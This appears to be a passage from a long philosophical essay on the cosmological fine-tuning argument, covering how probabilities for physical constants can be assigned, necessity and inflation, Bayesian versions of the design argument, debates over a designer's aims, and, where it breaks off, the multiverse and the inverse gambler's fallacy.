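The organisers of a lottery decide how many tickets there are and how to draw one. Barnes (2017), in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, uses an urn to show how much the probability of a result depends on the method of drawing. The urn holds one yellow ball and 99 purple ones. The probability of drawing yellow is 1 in 100 if we assume that whatever picks the ball ignores colour. Suppose we give that assumption a probability of one half, and split the rest evenly between a process that always picks yellow and one that always picks purple. The probability of yellow is then 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0, or about one in four, even though the urn holds the same balls.

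We do not know what process set the values of the constants, which values were possible, or how likely each was. Adams says that a full assessment of fine-tuning needs the probability distribution of each constant, and that physicists do not have these distributions. Philosophers have proposed three accounts of what the probabilities might be.

Physical probability belongs to processes in nature, such as the decay of an atom. If the constants are part of the laws, and "physically possible" means whatever the laws allow, then no other values are physically possible and the actual ones have probability 1. If instead some random process in the early universe had set the constants under deeper laws, those laws could give each value a real chance, much as the design of a roulette wheel does for each number. Physicists have speculated about such processes, but the evidence for fine-tuning does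 not include evidence of one.

Logical probability measures how strongly one statement supports another, regardless of what anyone believes. If we have no information about a constant, this account seems to require treating all its possible values as equally probable, which causes problems when there are infinitely many of them.

Epistemic probability measures how strongly a reasonable person should expect something. On this account, life-permitting constants are improbable if someone who did not know that life exists should not have expected them. We therefore have to pretend not to know that we are alive, like the reasoner Monton imagined. We also need a reason to expect other values. One is that the actual constants show no clear pattern that a simple theory might have predicted. Another is naturalness, the expectation that numbers without units will be neither very large nor very small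 unless something makes them so. Both are reasons to be somewhat surprised by the cosmological constant, but neither gives a numerical probability.

### Why an unlimited range breaks the calculation

Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup in 2001, and Mark Colyvan, Jay Garfield and Graham Priest in 2005, argued that the improbability of the constants cannot be calculated. If a constant could be any positive number, with the probability spread evenly, we could divide the possible values into intervals of equal width, each with the same probability p. Any n of these intervals have a total probability of np, which cannot exceed 1, so p is at most 1/n. Since n can be as large as we like, p must be zero. But the probabilities of all the intervals should add up to 1, and a sum of zeros is zero, so no ordinary probability distribution is uniform over an unlimited range.

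Some philosophers would drop the rule that infinitely many probabilities must add up in this way. The even spread is then allowed, but every finite interval still has probability zero. If life could survive with a strong force anywhere from a trillionth to a trillion times its actual strength, the life-permitting range would have probability zero, just as it would if life could tolerate a change of only 0.5%. Physicists' estimates of how narrow the range is would therefore make no difference to its probability. Colyvan and colleagues say that this "makes a mockery" of the claim that life-permitting universes in particular are improbable.

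Jeffrey Koperski replied that a defender of fine-tuning could accept this result. Perhaps life-permitting constants are improbable even when the range is wide. But if their probability on chance is zero, any rival hypothesis that gives them a positive probability is infinitely better supported than chance, including the hypothesis that an invisible being prefers a proton-to-electron mass ratio of 1,836.15. The argument works equally well for every finite range and every invented rival, so it gives no reason to believe any of these rivals.

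Others try to limit the range. John Leslie imagined a bullet that hits a lone fly on a large empty stretch of wall. We can suspect a marksman without knowing whether the rest of the wall is covered with flies. Robin Collins, a philosopher who defends the argument for design, similarly compares the life-permitting values with the values for which physicists can tell whether life would be possible. This range is finite, so the probabilities add up to 1, but it depends on how much physicists know. If they learned to calculate the effects of a strong force a thousand times stronger than they can handle now, the range would grow and the probability of life would fall, although the universe had not changed. Collins can accept this because he means epistemic probability, but then the improbability depends partly on how far our calculations reach.

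Barnes takes the limits on possible values from the theories. Constants exist only within a theory, so they cannot take values at which the theory breaks down. Current physics implies that a single particle with the Planck mass would be a black hole, so masses and energy densities cannot go above the Planck scale. A pure number need not have a limit, because its probability does not have to be spread evenly. Physicists usually expect such numbers to be close to 1, and many distributions tail off on either side and still add up to a total probability of 1. By this method, Barnes gives a life-permitting cosmological constant a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰. He used a generous limit for life, which rules out only universes that collapse within about a second or contain no structure at all.

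Barnes adds that the objection would make it impossible to test any theory with free parameters, because such a theory gives the data a definite probability only if it comes with a distribution for those parameters. This is a strong point against anyone who says that constants can never have probabilities, but physicists rarely need the whole distribution. As Barnes notes, to estimate a constant from an experiment it is often enough to assume that the distribution is flat near the measured value. When two theories share an unknown constant, its range affects both equally and mostly cancels. Chance and design do not share a distribution in this way, so the range does not cancel and the comparison depends on all of it.

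### How much the choice of distribution matters

The 2021 paper *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?* shows why an interval's width alone is a poor guide to its probability. It gives a distribution in which the infinitely long interval below minus one billion has a probability of almost zero. A narrow interval can have a probability close to 1.

In *Screams for Explanation* (2018), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder says physicists argue in a circle when they assume that a constant's distribution has a width of about 1 and then conclude that a typical value is about 1. If they had assumed a width of 10⁻¹⁴, they would have found values of about 10⁻¹⁴ typical. She adds that assigning probabilities to the distributions only raises the same question about those probabilities.

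With the other constants held fixed, Weinberg's limit for the cosmological constant is about 2 × 10⁻¹²⁰ of the Planck value. The probability that a positive constant falls below this limit depends on how we distribute probability over its possible values.

| Distribution of the constant, as a fraction of the Planck value | Probability of falling below Weinberg's limit |
|---|---|
| Even, from 0 to 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹²⁰ |
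| Even, with no upper limit | 0, or undefined |
| Even, from 0 to 10⁻¹²⁰ | 1 |
| Even across powers of ten, from 10⁻²⁰⁰ to 1 | 40% |
| Even across powers of ten, from 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 | 88% |

An even spread across powers of ten has some empirical support. The masses of the six quarks are the only direct evidence about how such constants are distributed, and Adams notes that they are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. For the cosmological constant, Weinberg preferred an ordinary even spread because zero is not a special value, so any smooth distribution should be nearly flat close to it. Spreading the probability across powers of ten would instead crowd it around zero. Weinberg's argument applies only within a narrow band of values near zero. It doesn't establish how much of the total probability lies in that band, and the probability of life depends on that share.

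A chance hypothesis must include probabilities, and "the constants came about by chance" includes none. Given a much better rival, physics can rule out the specific hypothesis that probability is spread evenly over values up to the Planck scale. Similarly, after Arbuthnot refuted the hypothesis of a fair die, every biased die remained possible. He had the christening records to help choose between them, but we have only one universe and cannot estimate a distribution from repeated draws. Hincks (2024), in *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?*, compares the problem with poker and concludes that nobody can calculate the improbability of the constants the way one calculates the chance of a full house.

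### Should life be sensitive to the constants?

Cory Juhl bases his comparison of life with a pebble on the idea of a "causally ramified" phenomenon, one whose existence depends on many varied facts that are logically independent of one another. Life needs long-lived stars, heavy elements and a solvent, among other things.

A simple calculation shows why a complicated phenomenon like life would be sensitive to the constants. Suppose life needs twenty independent conditions, each of which holds for half of the possible values of some constant. Each condition is easy to meet, but all twenty hold together in only 1 case in 2²⁰, or about 1 in a million. Finding that life occupies a millionth of the possibilities would therefore show only that life is complicated.

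Juhl's argument applies mainly to the version of the fine-tuning argument that treats physicists' discovery of the narrow life-permitting range as the new evidence. If a phenomenon like life would be sensitive to the constants whether or not anyone designed the universe, the discovery has nearly the same probability on both hypotheses and favours neither. The argument is weaker against someone who uses the existence of life itself as the evidence, because the improbability of twenty conditions holding together doesn't explain why they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction. Juhl takes it as given that life exists and asks whether its sensitivity is surprising, while Leslie and van Inwagen ask whether life-permitting conditions are surprising to someone who sets aside the knowledge that life exists.

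The calculation also assumes that each condition is indispensable. Adams's work on stars suggests otherwise, because stars that cannot make helium in one way may be able to make it in another. Such alternatives would make life less sensitive to the constants than Juhl expects. How sensitive it is remains a question for physics, and so far the answer differs from one constant to another.

Landsman goes further and holds that life is tuned to the universe, so nothing needs explaining. He takes his motto from the philosopher John Earman, who imagined a species of mud worms marvelling that they could not survive if mud conducted heat slightly differently. Worms evolve to suit their mud, which is a good answer to claims about the temperature of the Earth. It is a weaker answer to Weinberg's limit, because it is hard to see what could adapt in a universe without galaxies or stars.

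### A theory without free constants

Einstein believed that nature has no arbitrary constants and that its laws allow "only rationally completely determined constants", so that changing one of them would destroy the theory. The constants would then be necessary in the same way that pi is. Few physicists now seem to share this belief. When the *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025) asked what explains the values of the constants, only seven people (9%) chose necessity. The most popular answer, with 33%, was that the values are brute facts.

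Physicists still have good reasons to look for such a theory, and electric charge shows how one might work. An atom is neutral because the charge of a proton exactly balances the charge of an electron. In the basic version of the Standard Model, both charges are inputs, so their agreement looks like a remarkable coincidence, and life depends on it. Adams describes two possible explanations. In grand unified theories, which treat three of the forces as aspects of one, quarks and electrons belong to the same family and their charges have to match. No experiment has confirmed these theories. Alternatively, the quantum theory may be consistent only if the charges have certain ratios.

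An example from Barnes shows when a theory of necessity would deserve belief. On theory A, a constant could be anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. On theory B, a symmetry makes it exactly 0.5. An experiment finds that it lies between 0.25 and 0.65, which has probability 0.4 on A and 1 on B, a ratio of 2.5 to 1 in favor of B. A better experiment then finds that it lies within 0.00005 of 0.50002, which raises the ratio to 10,000 to 1. Adding the measured value to theory A as an extra assumption would make it fit the result equally well, but theory A with that assumption starts out 10,000 times less probable than theory A alone, which exactly cancels the gain. A theory of necessity is therefore better supported than chance only if it derives the constants from something other than the measurements.

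String theory, which treats particles as vibrations of tiny strings and may unite gravity with the other forces, once seemed likely to fix the value of every constant. But it appears to have an enormous number of lowest-energy states, or vacua, commonly estimated at 10⁵⁰⁰, each with its own effective laws and constants. Whether any of the other vacua exist as real universes is a separate question. If the estimate is right, string theory does not single out our constants. It would replace an unlimited range with a list of possibilities, like a lottery with a known number of tickets, but physicists would still need to know how the draw worked.

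### Inflation and the density of the universe

Physicists may already have explained one apparent coincidence, which is how close the universe's density is to a critical value. Whether the universe keeps expanding or collapses depends on how the two compare. According to Hincks, if the universe had been 1% denser one second after the Big Bang, it would have collapsed less than seven minutes later. If it had been somewhat less dense, it would have expanded too quickly for stars to form. In an ordinary expanding universe, any departure from the critical density grows with time, so a density near the critical value now must have been extraordinarily close to it at the beginning. Landsman puts the required precision at 55 decimal places or more.

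Inflation is the theory that the universe expanded extremely fast in the first fraction of a second. During such an expansion, a departure from the critical density shrinks instead of growing. According to Adams, the universe had to expand by a factor of e (about 2.72) about 60 times in succession. This multiplies distances by about 10²⁶ and divides the departure by the square of that, about 10⁵². The density therefore ends up close to critical from a wide range of starting values, so the starting value doesn't have to be carefully chosen. Inflation also explains why distant regions of the early universe had nearly the same density, and it correctly predicted the pattern of small variations in the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

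Inflation may have moved some of the tuning elsewhere. In one simple model that Adams works through, the ripples in density come out the right size only if a number that should be about 1 is instead about 10⁻¹⁴. The universe also has to begin in a state from which inflation can start, and physicists disagree about how special that state is. Landsman concludes that inflation merely shifts the problem, while Adams regards the question as unresolved. Even a partial shift can be progress, because inflation makes predictions that astronomers can check, unlike a bare assumption that the starting density was exactly right.

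It is also unclear whether a similar mechanism could explain the other constants. The critical density is a special value, so a process can drive the universe towards it for reasons unrelated to life. As far as anyone knows, the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, 1,836.15, is not special in that way.

### Would such a theory end the puzzle?

Suppose physicists found a theory that had no free constants and predicted the values of ours exactly. The constants would have probability 1 on that theory, so their life-permitting values would no longer be evidence for a designer over the theory. Someone could still ask why this theory is true and not another. That question resembles the demand for an author of the law behind the London births, and the improbability of the constants would no longer support it.

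The hypothesis that some unknown theory fixes the constants leaves open which values it fixes, and they might have been fatal to life. It therefore gives life no more definite a probability than the hypothesis that the constants came about by chance. Necessity is a strong competitor only as a specific theory that scientists have other reasons to accept, and no such theory is available yet. But ruling out the known candidates would not rule out necessity, because the correct theory may be one nobody has thought of. Biologists did not think of their explanation for the London sex ratio until long after 1712.

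Some physicists now apply the fine-tuning argument to the laws themselves. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Physics in Biology* (2026) compares the number of conditions life requires with the number of constants available to meet them. It argues that a typical set of laws with so many conditions and so few constants would not permit life at any values of its constants. Similarly, twenty unrelated equations in five unknowns usually have no solution. If so, our laws would have an exceptional form, and a theory that also fixed the values of the constants would not explain that form.

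The comparison with algebra depends on how narrow the ranges are. A condition that allows only a tiny range of values behaves much like an equation, but one that allows a hundredfold range does not, and many wide ranges can easily overlap. Adams's results for stars therefore weaken the argument. Calling our laws exceptional rather than typical also requires specifying which laws are possible and how probability is distributed among them, which is harder than doing so for the values of a single constant.

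## A designer of the constants: what the hypothesis predicts

In debates, William Lane Craig usually presents the fine-tuning argument as a short deduction: fine-tuning is due to physical necessity, chance or design; it is not due to necessity or chance; therefore it is due to design. This is an eliminative inference, so any difficulty in ruling out chance or necessity for the constants counts against the second premise. Even if physicists showed that both were very improbable, the deduction would still leave out how well a designer explains the constants.

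In 2019 Luca, a reader from Belgium, sent Craig an objection from the forum of Craig's website. The objection was that Craig dismisses chance and necessity because their probabilities are low, then accepts design without asking how probable it is. Someone else could dismiss necessity and design first and conclude that the constants are due to chance. Luca called this the prosecutor's fallacy, though it is closer to the other fault in the statistics used against Sally Clark, the failure to consider how rare double murder is.

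In *Formulating the Fine-Tuning Argument*, Craig (2019) replied that he states the argument as a deduction only to make it easy to remember. He considers it an inference to the best explanation, which requires assessing all three explanations, including design. If design had "an abysmally low probability", it might be a worse explanation than chance or necessity, weak as those are, and his second premise would be unjustified. He rejects the reversed argument because he thinks design is a better explanation than chance, so he considers that argument's second premise false.

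This answer gives up elimination as an independent method. Establishing the premise "not chance" requires comparing chance with design, and that comparison makes the deduction unnecessary. Craig still gives design an advantage. Quoting his own reply to Richard Dawkins, he concludes that the constants are due to design unless someone can show that design is even less plausible than its rivals. An inference to the best explanation has no such default, and a supporter of chance could claim one just as easily.

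John Hawthorne, a philosopher who defends the fine-tuning argument, points out in an article by the John Templeton Foundation that ruling out one hypothesis raises the probability of all the others, not just that of theism. Suppose someone gives chance a probability of 70%, design 10%, necessity 5%, and explanations nobody has thought of 15%. If chance is ruled out, the odds between the remaining hypotheses stay the same, so design rises to one in three and the unknown explanations rise to one in two.

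An earlier argument for design in the heavens failed because it left out a possible explanation. The Philosophers' Magazine describes how Richard Bentley and Isaac Newton argued at the end of the seventeenth century that gravity alone could not have made the solar system out of scattered matter, because the planets would have had to form almost exactly where they are, already moving at the right speeds. Bentley and Newton rejected such a coincidence and concluded that God had arranged the planets. Astronomers later worked out that planets condense from rotating clouds of gas and dust, which naturally gives them suitable orbits.

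### The argument in Bayesian form

Richard Swinburne, Robin Collins and Luke Barnes put the argument into the odds form of Bayes's theorem. With R for the fact that the constants are right for life, and D for the hypothesis that a designer set them, it reads

P(D | R) / P(not D | R) = (P(R | D) / P(R | not D)) × (P(D) / P(not D))

The defenders argue that life-permitting constants are extremely improbable without a designer and much less improbable with one. In *A Reasonable Little Question*, Barnes holds that physics supplies the first probability, which he puts at 1 in 10¹³⁶ for all the known cases of fine-tuning together. Spreading probability over unlimited ranges is problematic, but if we accept his figure, the odds in favour of a designer would be about 10¹²¹ to 1, even if the designer hypothesis started with a probability of one in a million and a designer had only one chance in a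 billion of making a life-permitting universe.

Because the calculation includes a number as small as 10⁻¹³⁶, the conclusion hardly changes whether the probability that a designer would make life is one half or one in a billion. But the argument depends heavily on whether we have any grounds for assigning a probability in that range.

### What would a designer make?

Sober argues that we recognise the work of designers because we know what human beings often and rarely make. The less a supposed designer resembles a human being, the less we know about what to expect. Jan Narveson calls creators without bodies a category that is "way, way out of control". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Venn raised this worry in 1866 and John Maynard Keynes in 1921.

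Swinburne answers by specifying that the designer is the God of traditional theism, who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. He thinks we can be at least moderately confident that such a God would make an orderly world with a place for beings like us. Collins likewise accepts that the evidence supports only a designer with some definite character. In Internet Infidels' *Clarifying the Case for Cosmic Design* (2008), he concedes to a critic that fine-tuning gives no reason to believe a generic design hypothesis.

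Barnes tries to assume less about the designer. If a designer could have n reasons for making a universe, and making life is one of them, the probability of life is at least 1/n. For design to do no better than chance, n would have to be about 10¹³⁶. But this assumes that the list of reasons is finite and that life is at least as good a reason as the average one. Philip Goff points out that any value of a constant is fine-tuned for something. The strong force has a strength of 0.007 on one common measure. Perhaps only a strength of 0.009 would give a universe exactly 10⁸⁰ neutrons, and a designer might want exactly that many. Such aims are endless, so a defender of design has to explain why life deserves more weight than a particular number of neutrons.

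Michael Rota's explanation is that the existence of rational beings with bodies is a great good, which gives any designer a strong reason to make them, whereas we can see no comparable reason for wanting 10⁸⁰ neutrons. This is the best answer available to Goff's example. It depends on the designer recognising what is good and caring about it, which Swinburne's God does by definition and an unspecified cosmic intelligence may not.

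A good God might not need fine-tuning. Theists believe that God is a mind without a body, so they already accept that minds can exist without planets or carbon. Sinhababu (2016), in *Divine Fine-Tuning vs. Electrons in Love*, adds that the laws linking physical states to consciousness might have been different. Under sufficiently permissive laws, any physical thing could have a mind, and intelligent life would be possible whatever the constants were. One reply is to treat the actual laws about consciousness as given and ask only about the constants. That is fair if both hypotheses make those laws equally probable, but Sinhababu argues that a designer who wanted minds would have chosen more permissive ones. Metcalf (2022), in *Against Indifference Objections to the Fine-Tuning Argument*, replies to a similar family of objections by arguing that the features in question are more surprising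 if there is no God.

Some believers also doubt that we can predict what God would do. Hincks, an astronomer affiliated with the Vatican Observatory, sees a possible conflict between the probabilistic argument and the traditional Jewish, Christian and Islamic view that God is largely beyond human description.

### Is one in a billion a generous figure?

Rota replies to all these doubts that the probability of a designer making life can be tiny without harming the argument. Even one in a billion would be far higher than the probability of life arising by chance. Similarly, Hawthorne and Isaacs (2018), in *Fine-tuning Fine-tuning*, think that any ordinary uncertainty about what God wants leaves a probability much greater than 1 in 10¹²⁰ that God would be interested in a universe like ours.

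Neil Manson rejects this reply in *How not to be generous to fine-tuning sceptics* (2018, in print 2020). Defenders present one in a billion as a concession that "only the most hardened sceptic" would refuse, but Manson denies that it is a concession. An all-powerful God could make physical life, minds without bodies, a mixture of the two, life sustained by miracles where the laws forbid it, or realms we can't imagine. If we have no reason to think that God prefers one option to another, the probability of a universe like ours is its share of all the options, and that share may be as small as the probability of such a universe arising by chance.

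The figure of one in a billion assumes that a designer would strongly favour life. If the possible universes are divided into 10¹³⁶ groups that are equally probable by chance, the life-permitting universes can be treated as one of those groups. The probabilities of what a designer would make cannot add up to more than 1, so at most a billion groups can have one chance in a billion each. Giving life that probability therefore places it among the billion groups the designer is most likely to make, with 10¹²⁷ times the average probability. Life may well belong there if it has the value that Rota claims for it. But the case for design then depends on that claim, which the smallness of the figure does not support.

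Defenders reply that Manson's doubt would also rule out inferences that seem sound. Barnes imagines scientists finding the opening of the Gospel of John written inside every atom. Anyone who refused to see this as evidence for God, on the grounds that we cannot know what God would write, would look foolish. Manson answers that doubting some claims about God's preferences does not commit him to doubting them all. Boyce (2026), in *Sceptical theists can endorse the fine-tuning argument*, finds a relevant difference between Barnes's example and the usual fine-tuning argument. We would read the atoms knowing that the Gospel exists and that many people believe it reveals God's purposes. In the usual fine-tuning argument, the existence of life is the evidence, so the reasoner must set aside human history, including the Gospel.

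"Not D" also covers more than chance, and anyone who may give small probabilities to designers may give them to undesigned causes that favour life. Some philosophers suggest that the universe exists because it is good that it should, and others that natural laws guide it towards life. Suppose that, if there is no designer, there is one chance in a billion that something of this kind is true and makes life certain. The probability of life without a designer is then at least one in a billion, not 1 in 10¹³⁶. Life would therefore be no more probable with Rota's designer, who makes life one time in a billion, than with no designer.

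A defender may call these rivals contrived, but Tokhadze argues in *Fine‐tuning, weird sorts of atheism and evidential favouring* that any standard loose enough to let us take God seriously as an explanation also requires us to take the stranger kinds of atheism seriously. On this view, fine-tuning may confirm the existence of God without favouring it over these rivals. To prefer God to them, a defender has to argue that God is more plausible even before we consider the constants, as Swinburne does by claiming that theism is an unusually simple hypothesis.

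### A designer who wants life

One way to avoid guessing a designer's wishes is to include them in the hypothesis. Jason Waller defends this with a comparison to detective work. A detective tests the hypothesis that Smith murdered Charles, not the hypothesis that Smith did something at the crime scene. Likewise, we can test the hypothesis that there is a designer who wants life. If that hypothesis is true, the constants are certain to permit life.

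Suppose someone assigns a prior probability of 1 in 100 to there being a designer, and thinks that one designer in 1,000 would want life and the others would want something incompatible with it. Suppose also that without a designer, the constants would have a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of permitting life.

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Probability of life-permitting constants | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
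| A designer, aims unspecified | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A designer who wants life | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A designer who wants something else | 999 in 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| No designer | 99 in 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ | about 1 in 10³⁰ |

Specifying the wish raises the likelihood a thousandfold and lowers the prior by the same factor. The first two rows therefore give the same product, and rewording the hypothesis does not make design more probable. In this example the odds still favor design by about 10²⁵ to 1, because the proportion of designers who would want life, 1 in 1,000, is much larger than 1 in 10³⁰. If that proportion were only 1 in 10³⁰, the probability of a designer would stay at 1 in 100 after the evidence. Similarly, a hypothesis that the dealer wanted exactly the bridge hand that came up explains the hand perfectly but deserves no more belief for doing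 so.

Waller's detective can test a specific accusation because police know enough about Smith and about murder to keep its prior probability from becoming tiny. We don't know what a cosmic designer would want. If we build particular aims into the design hypothesis, we can estimate its likelihood, but we still don't know the prior probability of a designer with those aims.

The Internet Infidels' *Two Fatal Problems with the Fine-Tuning Argument* (2015) also uses the large number of possible designers to parody Craig's deduction. If chance is ruled out because so many other sets of constants were possible, then God is ruled out as the tuner because so many other supernatural beings could have done the tuning. The parody depends on treating all these beings as about equally probable, which Swinburne would reject because he thinks one unlimited God is simpler than several limited ones. But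 that reply requires comparing prior probabilities, which the eliminative argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Does an improbable universe make God improbable?

Landsman thinks the Bayesian argument defeats itself. Let L be the existence of life, and suppose that a designer would produce life at least half the time. Then the probability that there is a designer but no life is no greater than the probability that there are both, so

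P(D) = P(D and L) + P(D and not L) ≤ 2 × P(D and L) ≤ 2 × P(L)

The prior probability of a designer is therefore at most twice the prior probability of life. Landsman concludes that if the probability of life is negligible, as the fine-tuning argument requires, the probability of a designer is negligible too.

The inequality is correct, but the fine-tuning argument does not require P(L) to be negligible. It requires life to be improbable if there is no designer. The overall probability also includes the possibility that there is one:

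P(L) = P(L | D) × P(D) + P(L | not D) × P(not D)

Suppose a designer has a prior probability of 10% and would make life half the time, while life without a designer has 1 chance in 10⁵⁰. Then P(L) is 5%, and Landsman's limit for P(D) is 10%, the same as the prior. Someone who gave life only 1 chance in 10⁵⁰ overall would have to give such a designer at most 2 chances in 10⁵⁰. But that person would already have been nearly certain that there was no designer, and defenders of the argument do not start out that certain.

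Hawthorne and Isaacs state the assumption in a passage that the University of Notre Dame reproduces. They suppose that theism was not "fantastically unlikely to begin with", which seems reasonable to them. An atheist can respond that the concept of God is incoherent, which would make the prior zero, or that the prior is too vague to be given a value. Landsman leans towards the second response and calls the meaning and value of P(D) obscure, and no measurement of the constants can settle whether he is right.

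Landsman makes a better objection, that the argument for design depends mostly on the assumption that life is special. Anyone who thinks life is special enough to need a creator could argue for one even if every possible set of constants allowed life. He also thinks a benign creator would prefer a universe robustly suited to life over one that only just allows it. If he is right, fine-tuning is evidence against design.

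### Evidence that everyone already had

People knew that the universe permits life before modern physics. In Bayesian reasoning, a fact that already has a probability of 1 cannot change the probability of anything else. Clark Glymour raised this difficulty, known as the problem of old evidence, for the whole Bayesian approach in 1980. In response, Collins, who supports the design argument, and Bradley Monton, who criticises it, both rely on the imaginary reasoner from the firing-squad debate, who does not know that life exists.

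Such a reasoner has less evidence to support the prior. Monton notes that the reasoner cannot use anything the Bible reports about Jesus to make God more probable, because the Bible could not exist without life. That leaves arguments from reason alone and from very general facts, such as the existence of a universe. Collins allows the reasoner more evidence by considering only a few constants at a time, so the reasoner can treat the laws, the initial conditions and the other constants as known.

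John Roberts and Roger White avoid the imaginary reasoner by treating life as already known and physicists' discovery of the narrow range as the new evidence. White calls laws "stringent" if life needs delicately adjusted constants and "lax" if it does not. To argue that stringent laws, given life, favour design, he assumes that such laws alone would not be evidence against a designer for someone who did not know about life.

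Jonathan Weisberg argues that defenders of design are not entitled to that assumption. They believe that a designer makes life more probable and that stringent laws make it less probable. So someone who learned only that the laws were stringent should think a designer less probable, unless the designer favours some life-permitting universes over others. White (2011), in *What fine-tuning's got to do with it*, replies that he does not have to assume that the designer prefers stringent laws.

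A simplified example shows where they disagree. Suppose there are two kinds of laws. Lax laws permit life at half of their possible settings, and stringent laws at one in a million. Without a designer, the two kinds are equally probable and the setting is random. The probability of life is then about 1 in 4, and the probability of stringent laws given life is about 2 in a million. These probabilities can be compared with those for a designer who is certain to make life.

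| How the designer chooses | Probability of stringent laws | Ratio for design from life alone | Further ratio from finding stringent laws | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks either kind of law evenly, then adjusts the constants | 1 in 2 | 4 | 250,000 | 1 million |
| Picks evenly among all life-permitting universes | 2 in a million | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Always picks lax laws | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

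White's view corresponds to the first row and Weisberg's to the second. On Weisberg's view, stringent laws without any information about life would count against a designer by 250,000 to 1. The existence of life under such laws then favors a designer by a million to 1. Together these favor a designer by 4 to 1, the same as life alone. Physicists' discoveries about the constants would therefore add nothing to the argument from life alone, which people could have made in the Middle Ages. The last row represents Landsman's creator, who would never use stringent laws.

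Dorst and Dorst, in *Splitting the (In)Difference*, think the first two rows are both reasonable and that we should be unsure which is right. They defend White's row with an analogy. If we know that a novelist wants the hero to overcome a challenge, we have no reason to expect an easy challenge, because the novelist can make the hero succeed anyway. Likewise, a designer with complete control over the constants can choose any laws and still get life. In the example, someone who gives the first row a probability of 1 in 1,000 and divides the rest between the other two in any way should still treat stringent laws as evidence for design, by about 250 to 1.

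With more realistic numbers, very little confidence in White's view is required. Dorst and Dorst take 1 in 10⁵³ as a generous estimate of the share of settings that permit life. On that figure, stringent laws support design for anyone who gives White's view a probability above 2 in 10⁵³, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 175 times in a row. Rota's reply about one in a billion has the same form but concerns a different unknown. The reply is more convincing here, because the idea of choosing the laws first and the constants afterwards is easy to understand and has some appeal, whereas the sceptics complained that we had no basis for judging the designer's aims. But Dorst and Dorst assume from the start that the designer is intent on making life, and that assumption still lowers the prior probability of design.

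Boyce uses the same kind of evidence to answer a difficulty for religious believers. Many of them are sceptical theists, who hold that God may have reasons we cannot see for allowing suffering. Narveson complains that people who call God's ways mysterious when asked about evil cannot claim to know that God would want life. Donahue (2024), in *Sceptical theism undermines the fine-tuning argument. Mostly*, argues that the main defences of sceptical theism weaken the fine-tuning argument, with one exception. Boyce's version already treats the existence of life as known, so it can also treat human history as known, including the many times people believed that God had revealed a wish to create living things. Boyce argues that even an atheist can accept that, if there is a God, some of those beliefs about God's intentions have a fair chance of being right.

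Boyce also has to show that stringent laws are improbable without a designer. Cory Juhl would expect anything as complicated as life to depend sensitively on the constants. Boyce replies that sensitivity is different from stringency, by which he means that physical considerations make life-permitting values improbable. If physics made it probable that a constant would fall within the narrow range that permits life, life would be sensitive to the constant, but the laws would not be stringent.

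Boyce's calculation then works roughly as follows. Suppose that without a designer there was at least 1 chance in 10¹⁰ of lax laws, and that lax laws permit life at least 1 time in 10¹⁰. The probability of life was then at least 10⁻²⁰. If stringent laws permit life at most 1 time in 10⁶⁰, their probability given that life exists is at most 10⁻⁴⁰. A critic must either argue that lax laws were almost impossible or question the figure of 1 in 10⁶⁰. The second is easier, because such figures depend heavily on the distribution chosen for the constants.

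The other half of the argument is less secure. Weisberg and Hans Halvorson ask why a God who wanted life would choose laws that make it so hard to get. Boyce answers that nothing is hard for an all-powerful being, and that God might have wanted especially beautiful laws or wanted people to find a trace of design. Boyce thinks the reported revelations make such motives plausible enough. But reports that God wanted living things don't show whether God would prefer to make them under strict laws or easy ones, and this version of the argument already treats the existence of living things as known. Boyce's conclusion also holds only in comparison with naturalism, here the view that nothing like God exists and only physical factors set the constants.

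## Many universes as a further explanation

Naturalism leaves open how many universes there are. If there are very many, and the constants vary from one to another, some universes will probably permit life by chance. Only those can contain observers, so every observer will find constants that look fine-tuned. *Cosmological fine-tuning* (Lewis, Barnes and Goff, 2025) considers this multiverse hypothesis alongside traditional theism and a pantheistic God of limited power.

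The multiverse is easy to overlook on a list of chance, necessity and design, but it belongs under chance because it involves no aim of producing life. People who rule out chance usually calculate the probability that a single universe permits life, and that calculation may not rule out chance if there are many universes. Newspapers made a similar calculation about New Jersey's double lottery winner and forgot how many past winners were still playing. If each universe has one chance in a million of permitting life, a single universe will almost certainly be barren, but the probability that at least one in ten million permits life is about 99.995%.

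Extra universes help explain fine-tuning only if their constants differ. Wilson (2020), in *Anthropic Contingency*, considers an infinite space with the same constants everywhere. Such a space contains endless copies of our surroundings, but if its constants had been fatal to life, every region would have been barren. To get varying constants, physicists usually combine two theories. In eternal inflation, the early rapid expansion of space stops in some regions and continues between them, so our universe is one bubble among many. String theory allows many sets of constants, and each bubble might have one of them. Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, points out that nobody has direct evidence for this combined theory over one in which every bubble has the same physics. Its supporters often cite fine-tuning as the reason to prefer it.

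### The inverse gambler's fallacy

In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that this reasoning commits what he called the inverse gambler's fallacy. His target was the physicist John Wheeler's idea of an oscillating universe, which expands and collapses repeatedly. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, quote his story of a gambler invited to bet on how many times the dice have rolled that evening. The gambler asks to see the next roll first. It is a double six, and he concludes that there have probably been many rolls. But this roll had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six whether it was the first of the evening or the hundredth, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

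In 2000, Roger White extended the charge to every kind of multiverse. He assumed that the constants have n equally probable settings, that only one permits life, and that each universe gets its setting independently of the others. His proof has four steps.

1. With one universe, the probability that some universe permits life is 1/n. With N universes it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᴺ, which is larger. The fact that some universe permits life therefore supports many universes over one.
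2. Call our universe alpha. If alpha is the only universe, the probability that it permits life is 1/n. If there are others, the probability is still 1/n, because their settings have no effect on alpha's.
3. The fact that alpha permits life is therefore equally probable on both hypotheses and supports neither.
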